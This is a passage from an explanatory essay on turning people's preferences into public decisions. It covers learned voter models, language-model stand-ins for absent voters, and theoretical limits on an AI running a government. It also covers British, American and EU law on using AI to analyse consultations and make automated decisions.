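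Using the priorities to break ties had a large effect on some patients. About 62% of patients found a match over five simulated years with or without the priorities, but with them the most favoured patients found one nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, because the online workers they surveyed may not represent the public and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with cancer in remission.

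### People who built models of themselves

The WeBuildAI project at 412 Food Rescue kept each participant's model separate and let them inspect it. Before the project, the charity's dispatchers each had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee and colleagues recruited the charity's staff, donors and volunteers, along with staff of recipient organisations. Nobody took part as a client of those organisations, so the organisations' staff spoke for the people who ate the food. All but one of the participants were white.

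Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, recent donations and other factors. Many also wrote a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen people then compared the model learned from their choices with their own rule, without knowing which was which, and ten preferred the model. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, models of people who answered up to 100 questions predicted roughly 90% of their choices. For the eight people who left the project early, the figure was 82%.

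The model that best predicts a person's answers may not be the one they want to act for them. One man from a recipient organisation chose the rule he had written himself, which predicted 76% of his answers, over the learned model, which predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and did not trust his case-by-case answers. Writing a rule and choosing between pairs also drew out different views. A staff member's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs favoured short trips, because the pairs made her think of daily operations.

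Nearly all participants wanted some groups to have more votes than others. The researchers averaged the participants' proposals and divided each group's votes equally among the models of its members.

| Group | Models | Share of the votes (%) | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
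| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Each staff member thus had about five times the influence of a person from a recipient organisation. Participants justified this by saying that staff know the whole operation. That is a reason to trust the staff's judgment, but it does not show that they have more at stake.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all, was 68 under the dispatchers and 42 under the system. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of donations instead of 5%. Choosing recipients at random would have brought the index down to 32, so the more even spread is weak evidence that the models chose well. The results on poverty and distance are more impressive. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%,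 while the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But the dispatchers may have had good reasons for their choices that the records left out.

### Which voting rules tolerate wrong predictions

Even a model that is right 90% of the time will put many organisations in the wrong order when it ranks hundreds of them. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules would still produce the same result as people's true rankings. They assumed that each pair of options a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely by a constant factor. Under this assumption, models often swap neighbours in a ranking but rarely confuse the top with the bottom.

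Errors of this kind can overturn a majority. Suppose the town ranks ten timetables. The 55 riders put timetable P first and Q second, while the 45 night workers put Q first and P last, so P beats Q by 55 to 45. If the models swap P and Q for a fifth of the riders but make no mistakes about the night workers, Q wins by 56 to 44. The Borda scores barely change. With 9 points for first place and 0 for last, Q leads by 845 to 495 on the true rankings and by 856 to 484 on the predicted ones.

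Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options are far enough apart in average Borda points, the probability that errors reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that any rule that follows majority votes whenever those votes form a consistent ranking, such as the Kemeny rule, lacks this protection. For any level of error, there are elections with clear majorities that the errors will probably reverse.

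This gives a reliable way to find the result a Borda count would have produced, but it does not make that result right. In the bus town, the result would still be A.

The proof also treats each model's errors as independent of the others'. If any two models' errors have a correlation r, the average error of n models has a variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n),

where σ² is the variance of one model's error. With r = 0.1, averaging 100 models removes only as much error as averaging about nine independent ones, and a million models are no better than ten. Errors can be correlated because every model uses the same incomplete list of features, or because one language model produced all the predictions.

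### Language models as stand-ins for absent voters

Virtual democracy needs answers from everyone it represents, so it cannot represent the 40 night workers who never returned a form. Some researchers therefore give a language model a description of a person, called a persona, and ask it to fill in the ballot.

Early results were discouraging. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared language models with people in a participatory budgeting experiment and found that the models approved different numbers of projects and paid more attention to cost. Adding personas brought the models closer to people on some topics but made them more self-interested than people were. No level of randomness in the output produced votes that were both as varied as people's and similar to them. Newer models may do better, but the study shows which differences to test for.

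A simulation can be wrong about many individuals and still be nearly right about the total. Suppose software predicts whether each resident prefers A or C, and is right for 70% of the people in each group. It gets 30 of the 100 ballots wrong, but the mistakes mostly cancel out, so it predicts a 52 to 48 lead for A when the actual count is 55 to 45. Another program gets only ten ballots wrong, but all ten belong to night workers it mistakes for riders, so it predicts 65 to 35. The council therefore needs to know the direction of the errors in each group as well as the overall accuracy.

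*Generative AI voting* (2024) found that language models had trouble representing individuals in participatory budgeting, but that simulating absentees' votes restored some of the consistency that results lose when turnout is low. The gains depended on using a fair voting method such as Equal Shares. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), a later overview that covers the same experiment, says it involved more than 50,000 AI personas in 363 scenarios of participatory budgeting and national elections. The overview starts from the low turnout in Aarau, where it reports that 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted, or 12%. It also reports that results under majority voting were much more vulnerable to wrong predictions, and that fair methods were better at keeping winning projects that would have lost without the simulated votes.

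With the true votes on the bus town's £100,000 budget for small projects, the standard method funds four daytime projects, and Equal Shares funds two daytime and two night projects. If software mistakes six riders for night workers, the night projects have 51 supporters and the daytime ones 49. The standard method then funds four night projects, but Equal Shares still funds two of each. When a method divides money roughly in proportion to support, a small error in the estimate of support has little effect on the result.

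The experiment does not establish what real absentees want, because researchers can check a simulated ballot only against a real one, and absentees cast none. Restoring a known result after hiding some ballots is easier if the hidden voters resemble the others. In the bus town, software that gives the 40 silent night workers the same utilities as the five who responded would reproduce the reweighted totals exactly, and would be as wrong as those totals if most of the 40 get lifts home. *Generative AI voting* limits its proposal to people who want to take part but face obstacles, such as poor digital skills or a lack of trust. It excludes people who abstain on purpose, but the council can't tell from silence which group someone belongs to.

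A council can use simulated answers without assuming they are accurate. It can survey a random sample of residents, simulate the same people's answers, and use the average difference between the two to correct the simulated result for the whole town. If the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the real ones, the survey becomes about as informative as one twice its size, but at a correlation of 0.3 the gain is only about 10%.

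### A few statements for a whole population

Language models can also write the options. In generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, software uses people's free-text opinions to produce a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. With 100 residents and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

If all the residents in any group of 20 would rate some statement 4 out of 5 or higher, the method guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher. The software searches for the statement and the group of 20 residents for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to those residents, sets them aside and repeats the search among the rest.

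To prove this, suppose 20 residents would all rate some statement at 4 or higher. When the software sets aside the first of them, all 20 are still available, so it could have chosen that statement for them. The statement it chose must therefore be at least as good, so the first resident rates it at 4 or higher.

The 45 night workers are a large enough group to qualify for this protection if the list has five statements. If it has two, each must represent 50 people, and the night workers are too few to qualify on their own. The guarantee also covers only one member of each group, and it holds only if the language model can find the best statement and predict everybody's ratings. The list could show councillors the main views in the town more fairly than a count of themes, but it would not choose a bus plan.

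### Could an AI run a government?

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) considers software that makes a long series of decisions for a society. The paper calls the software aligned if it always acts to maximise expected future welfare. Welfare at each moment is a power mean of everyone's utilities, and later moments count for less. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is *probably approximately aligned* if it comes within ε of the best possible result with probability at least 1 − δ.

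They prove that such a policy exists if the software has a sufficiently accurate world model, which predicts how each action would change society. For every action in every possible state of society, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, a measure of how far apart they are, must be less than

ε² × (1 − γ)⁶ ÷ (8 × ΔU²).

Here γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and ΔU is the range of possible utilities. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9. Total future welfare can then vary by 10. If we accept a loss of 1, the limit is 0.000000125. A world model that puts an event's probability at 50.03% is too inaccurate if the true probability is 50%.

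The policy they construct also asks people to rate imagined futures. Under the utilitarian rule, the number of people it must ask is at least

N ÷ (1 + N/(2K)),

where N is the size of the population and K is the number of futures it samples to judge one action. With the same numbers, three possible actions, δ = 0.05 and even a perfect world model, their formulas put K at about 760 million. In a country of 10 million, more than 99% of people would have to rate all of those futures before the software had evaluated a single action. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, and a cleverer method might need far fewer. But in practice only models of the people could answer so many questions, whereas the proof assumes that the answers are people's real utilities.

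It also assumes that preferences never change and that people can judge an entire state of society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that anyone could use such a policy as a main tool for social decisions, because it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

A more modest proposal is to block an existing system's dangerous actions. The filter allows an action only if, with high probability, society could still reach an agreed level of welfare afterwards. This works with any world model, but the worse the model is, the fewer actions pass, until the system can do nothing. Inaction also harms people. For example, if the filter blocks every change to a transport timetable, night workers who have no service home must keep walking.

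### Frozen views, small groups and persuasion

A model of a voter responds to new facts if they are among its features. In the food project, an organisation that has received nothing for 12 weeks can move up the ranking without anyone answering another question. But the weights stay fixed until the model is retrained, and people's views can change quickly, so critics are partly right if they object that models preserve old opinions. Thirteen participants answered 50 to 100 further questions to retrain their models after writing out their rules.

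Lee and colleagues hope to let people update their models at any time, but those who don't will keep their old ones. The council could check whether the models are out of date by asking 15 randomly chosen residents to answer 50 new comparisons each every year. Those 750 answers would probably be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. Other ways of deciding also preserve old opinions, as the lung weights did for three years.

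Models may also miss the needs of minorities. One cause is a feature missing from the sample cases. If none of them mentions low floors, wheelchair users can answer a thousand questions and their models still won't learn that they need low floors. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues describe similar limits in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, a study of two American school districts where families rank schools themselves and an algorithm assigns the places. No ranking format can cover every need, and parents with less time and money find it harder to work out a ranking that expresses theirs.

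Another cause is pulling each person's model towards the average, the usual remedy for having too few answers. This can hurt a majority as well. In the bus town, the average resident gains 0.28 from C compared with A. If software moves each person's estimated gain halfway to that average, a night worker's falls from 0.80 to 0.54, and a rider's loss of 0.15 becomes a gain of 0.06. A vote of the models would then favour C by 100 to 0. The total gain is unchanged, so the error matters if the council counts votes but not if it adds up utilities.

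Separate models can also make disagreement easier to see. The food project's software showed dispatchers how each group ranked a recipient. A staff member discovered that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and thought this was because she had mainly heard from those who complained. A volunteer noticed that the staff gave little weight to the poverty measures she cared about most, so she trusted the organisation less.

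The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can persuade a model. A rider who hears a hospital cleaner describe the walk home may decide to support night buses, but the model will keep counting the rider as a vote for daytime ones until somebody asks the rider again. Robertson and colleagues cite experiments on dividing goods and chores in which participants wanted to talk and find compromises that the algorithm had not offered. They also found that adding up families' individual choices did little for shared goals such as integrated schools.

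Lee and colleagues can reply that building a model helps people think a question through. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rule that size should not matter. Participants also saw how other groups' models differed from their own. But the people who completed the project had at least four individual sessions with researchers over a year. A town that collected comparisons through a website would get the models without most of that reflection.

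## Should the learned score settle the decision?

Whether a town models its residents or simply adds up their ratings, it still has to decide whether the result is binding. The argument for making it binding has three premises:

1. The score tracks the welfare of the people affected.
2. Officials who decide without it are biased or slow.
3. Anyone can check a published formula, but nobody can check an official's private reasoning.

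Nobody observes a town's total welfare, so a mistake in the learned score can go unnoticed for years. Formulas do often beat experts at predictions that researchers can check against what happens later. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health or behaviour with those from a statistical formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

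The argument also compares the score with officials who don't have it, but a council could give officials the score and let them decide. So even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the score should bind anyone.

### When people prefer what is worse for them

Some preferences rest on false information. Suppose a leaflet prints the wrong timetable, so night workers in the bus town think plan C's last bus leaves before their shift ends. They rate C at 0.10 instead of 0.80. C's total falls from 49.75 to 18.25 and B wins with 28.25, although everyone answered honestly and the council added up the ratings correctly.

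People also learn to want what they can get. Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen gives an example from a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had come to accept their condition as normal, not that they were healthier.

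A night worker who has walked home for ten years may likewise say they hardly need a bus. B scores higher than C once the night workers rate C below about 0.32, so the council picks the wrong plan if they are so used to walking that they understate C's value to them by about 60%.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin worried about external preferences, which concern what other people should get. In his example, a town chooses between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents never swim but support the pool because they admire athletes. Their votes double-count the swimmers' interest, just as the car owner's sympathy double-counted the hospital cleaners'. Hostile preferences are worse. If 80 riders and 20 night workers lived in the bus town, C would beat A by 36 to 32. But if the riders resented spending money on night workers and each rated C just over 0.05 lower, A would win.

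The philosopher Mark Sagoff pointed out that people want different things as consumers and as citizens. He asked his students about a ski resort that Disney planned for Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to hike there, yet nearly all thought the government should not allow the resort. Sagoff also wrote that he hated the bus but voted for politicians who would tax petrol to pay for public transport. A survey of how often he would ride the bus would record almost none of that support. In his view, people's wants as citizens are judgments about what the community should do, and officials should examine the reasons for those judgments rather than measure how strongly people hold them.

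### Who launders the preferences?

Utilitarians can reply that the council should count the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and thought carefully. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, took this view and also left out preferences based on malice or envy. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences".

Respondents can do most of the laundering themselves when their preferences are misinformed, because the council can send out the right timetable and ask again. With adaptive preferences, an official has to do it, which means claiming to know better than the widow how she is. Outside evidence sometimes helps. For example, a doctor could examine her, and the council could ask night workers in another town how much they value a bus they have used for a year.

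People who say they are content aren't always mistaken, however. Many disabled people rate their lives higher than others expect. An official who dismissed those ratings as adaptation would be judging disabled lives from outside, and the federal government refused Oregon's Medicaid plan partly because the plan relied on such judgments.

External preferences are hard to remove because a ballot doesn't show the voter's motive. A rider who votes for A out of resentment casts the same vote as one who just wants a daytime bus. Removing all external preferences would also discard the car owner's concern for hospital cleaners and Sagoff's support for public transport. Dworkin and Sagoff partly agree, since neither would add these views to the total as if they were personal benefits. A council could ask residents what each plan would do for them and use only those answers for the total. It could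 ask separately what the town should do and why. Residents may not keep the two apart, but the council would at least have asked for the right information.

### Are officials biased or slow?

DSIT says a full review of free text often takes teams many months. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a trial in which a planning service in Cambridge cut the time for analysing responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. But the council saves that time even if the result isn't binding, so the slowness of manual review justifies using software to help read responses but doesn't justify letting it make the decision.

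Officials can be biased. The London borough of Lambeth consulted residents in 2023 on restricting through traffic in West Dulwich. According to the High Court's 2025 ruling in *West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth*, the officials' report described a drop-in session at a library as an opportunity to look at the plans and ask questions, but left out the crowd's hostility and the fact that all the staff had withdrawn at lunchtime. The judge called the passage "a masterclass in selective partial reporting". Another council document said that a minority of respondents had opposed some part of the scheme, when 67.5% were dissatisfied. The council would have found it much harder to make that claim if the total had been published.

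A formula can't correct a biased question, though. In 2012 another London borough, Haringey, faced a cut in government funding for council tax relief, a discount for poorer households. It asked residents how to share out a reduction in the discount, but did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, cut other services or use its reserves. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) notes that only about 20 of the 1,287 responses raised other ways to find the money. A model trained on those responses would have estimated almost no demand for the alternatives.

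### What deliberation adds

A tally limits the decision to the options on the form, which a discussion could change. For example, an official who has to reply to the comment about plan C's last bus and the hospital shift will probably think of running a later bus, which wasn't an option on the form.

Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, argues that having to answer critics can change officials' minds. An employee told to rebut a comment may develop doubts while writing, whereas an agency can instruct software to reject every critical comment. Aida concedes that officials may be attached to their proposals before any comments arrive. She relies mostly on argument rather than measurement, but American agencies sometimes change rules after hearing from the public. Deliberation has its own bias, since confident speakers with time to attend tend to dominate it.

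### Can people check the formula?

Anyone can check that 45 × 0.80 = 36, and can also see a choice that an official might never state. Suppose the council publishes a weight of 0.20 for night workers' benefits and 1 for riders'. A then wins with 22 points, compared with 21.05 for B and 20.95 for C. A hospital cleaner who works nights can challenge that weight, which she couldn't do if councillors had simply preferred A. She can ask why her benefit counts for a fifth of a rider's, and point out that C would win if the weight were above 0.23.

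She can't check where the 0.80 came from as easily if a language model inferred it from people's comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. Lee cites an AI researcher, Hans van Oostrom, who says it is generally impossible to understand how most current systems reach their conclusions. Outsiders can still check the AI's labels against the comments, but only if the agency publishes both.

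Even people who know the rules may not be able to predict the result. From 2011, San Francisco assigned children to schools with an algorithm that combined families' rankings with the schools' priorities and available places. Its designers expected it to be easy to explain, and in theory no family could gain by misreporting its ranking. For *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed the applications of 4,594 children. They found distrust, stress and widespread attempts to game the system. By 2018 many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

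At least 12 of the 13 parents came from households with a university degree, so they were not typical of the city. That makes the finding more worrying, because parents with less education probably found the system no easier to understand.

### What British law requires

A British public body that consults people must do it fairly, whether a statute requires the consultation or the body chose to hold it. The courts apply four requirements, called the Gunning principles after a case from 1985. The public body must:

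1. consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
2. give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently;
3. allow enough time for both;
4. take the responses conscientiously into account when it decides.

The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in the Haringey case, Moseley, and ruled that the consultation was unlawful. Haringey should have briefly described the other ways of finding the money and said why it had rejected them. Lord Wilson based this on fairness, while Lord Reed relied on the purpose of the particular statute, which was to let the public participate in the decision. The court did not order a new consultation, because that would have been disproportionate.

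British courts do not seem to have ruled yet on the use of AI to read consultation responses. The closest precedent, the High Court's *HS2 v SST* (2013), concerns a human contractor. In 2011 the government consulted on compensation for people whose homes would lose value because of HS2, a planned high-speed railway. The contractor who analysed the responses missed most of what a campaign group, HS2 Action Alliance, had written about compensation. Officials had read the full response separately, but the judge held that what counts is what the minister considered. A minister may rely on a summary if it includes the facts that give the matter its shape and substance. The judge found that the minister had not conscientiously considered this response and, according to the Court of Appeal, ruled the compensation consultation unlawful.

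In the West Dulwich case, the 67.5% did not decide the outcome, and the judge rejected the complaints about how Lambeth had run the consultation because nothing had gone "clearly and radically wrong". Lambeth lost because its officials' final report never mentioned one 53-page presentation from residents, which included accident data. Local Government Lawyer explains that the court found it unreasonable to ignore such relevant material. Lambeth would still have lost if software had correctly counted the presentation as one more objection. The same reasoning would presumably apply if software dropped an attachment, or if it labelled everything correctly but the council saw only the totals.

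Decision-makers can consider consultation responses without following them. Campaigners against the government's aviation strategy argued that ministers had ignored responses that favoured managing demand for flights. The court dismissed all 12 grounds of their challenge in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Challenges to the Jet Zero Strategy grounded*.

Lawyers' guidance on AI is similar. Pinsent Masons' *How the UK public sector can avoid judicial review* (2024) says decision-makers need not read thousands of responses themselves, but an AI summary must be fair and give the most important points enough prominence. It also warns against fettering discretion, which means giving up in advance a choice that the law requires a public body to make. A council that promised to build whichever plan scored highest would risk doing this unless a statute allowed it. The Consultation Institute's *AI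 in consultation analysis* advises officials to treat AI output as a first draft, check it against the responses and record the checks. The institute sells training in this, but the HS2 ruling supports its advice.

### What American law requires

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them and respond to the significant ones, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. A comment's significance depends on its content, not on how many copies the agency receives.

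Agencies therefore don't have to follow a majority of comments, but people disagree about whether agencies may give any weight to the number of comments on each side. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Richard J. Pierce, Jr. on the Harmful Public Misperception*, the legal scholar Richard Pierce blames many of the problems with mass comments on a mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. Mendelson (2021) replies that the views of ordinary people can be relevant and even important. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Mass Comment Wars* (2021), ACUS left the question open in its recommendation on mass comments.

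Courts have not settled how much of this work AI may do. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite an appeals court's warning that an agency may break the law if it depends on "severely skewed" staff summaries of comments. They think this warning could also apply to summaries written by a language model. They also argue, by analogy with the rules on mathematical models, that an agency must explain why it chose its model, how it instructed the model and how it checked the output. They are responding to a proposal from the US DOGE Service, a government efficiency office, that allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. They call their analysis provisional and leave open how it applies when staff do substantial work themselves.

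People can't challenge a use of AI they don't know about. In October 2025 an advocacy group sued the Department of Education to find out whether the department had used AI to review and answer comments, according to Student Defense (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports a proposal that agencies publish their instructions to the software, have people review its work and audit it regularly.

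### Do the rules on automated decisions apply?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Britain had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under the new rules, people must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

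The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* that the British rules apply only if a decision significantly affects a person and nobody was meaningfully involved in making it. The rules protect the person whose data the software processed. Choosing plan C affects everyone in the bus town but is not a decision about any particular resident, so the rules would normally not apply, even if software made the choice alone. They probably would apply if software then decided which residents qualified for a free night pass and that decision significantly affected them.

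A general formula can also produce individual decisions. When the pandemic prevented exams in 2020, the British government used a single algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted for each school leaver, based partly on their school's past results. Pinsent Masons reports that the government abandoned the adjustments after widespread complaints and a threatened court case.

Calling a score advisory doesn't always avoid these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that in 2025 the same court confirmed people's right to a real explanation of the logic behind such decisions. A resident refused a bus pass by software therefore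 has a clearer legal right to an explanation than a town whose bus plan the software chose. The town must rely mainly on consultation law and on equality law, which requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions affect groups such as disabled people.

### Options between advice and automation

| Design | In the bus town | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory score | Councillors see the totals, decide and give reasons | They may follow the score without thinking |
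| Published weights with a right to challenge | C wins unless somebody shows that a figure or weight is wrong | Challenges take time and skill |
| Human choice among computed options | Software finds the best plan under several sets of weights, and councillors choose | Whoever sets up the calculation controls the shortlist |
| Limits set by rights | The council rules out unacceptable plans, then picks the highest total | Somebody has to define what is unacceptable |

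An advisory score lets councillors weigh arguments that no total can capture, but this only matters if they do so. If they have followed the score in all of their last 200 decisions, it is in effect binding. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, recommend that a named person answer for every decision a language model contributed to. That person could be required to explain each decision in writing, whether they followed the score or departed from it.

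People should have the right to challenge how the software interpreted their responses, as well as the weights. According to DSIT's record, Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and each department handles complaints. But a resident has grounds to appeal if the software recorded their objection as support. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that analyses group discussions while the participants are still in the room so they can correct its interpretation, though this doesn't help people who didn't attend.

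Officials in San Francisco chose among computed school schedules, and councillors could choose among bus plans the same way. But software that returns only plans with the highest weighted total would never return plan B, because A has the highest total when the night workers' weight is below about 0.23 and C has the highest when it is above. Councillors who like B as a compromise would have to request it specifically, and would learn that no weighting of the two groups' benefits ranks it first.

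Dworkin saw rights as the remedy for external preferences. Since a vote can't separate hostile motives from ordinary ones, he wanted rights to keep some decisions from being made by majority vote. A council could similarly rule out any plan that wheelchair users can't use, however high its total. A minimum level of welfare is harder to set. If no group may fall below 0.10, the council must reject A, which gives night workers nothing, and C wins. If the minimum is 0.30, no plan passes, since even C gives riders only 0.25.

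The right combination depends partly on how often the decision comes up. A town chooses a bus plan every few years, so a council meeting is a small burden compared with the harm of a mistake, and an advisory score within legal limits is enough. Surgeons need an answer about a donor lung within hours, and letting staff reweigh every case would bring back the inconsistency that common rules are meant to prevent. Binding weights make more sense for donor lungs, provided patients can challenge them at regular reviews and doctors can report a wrong figure before the next offer.
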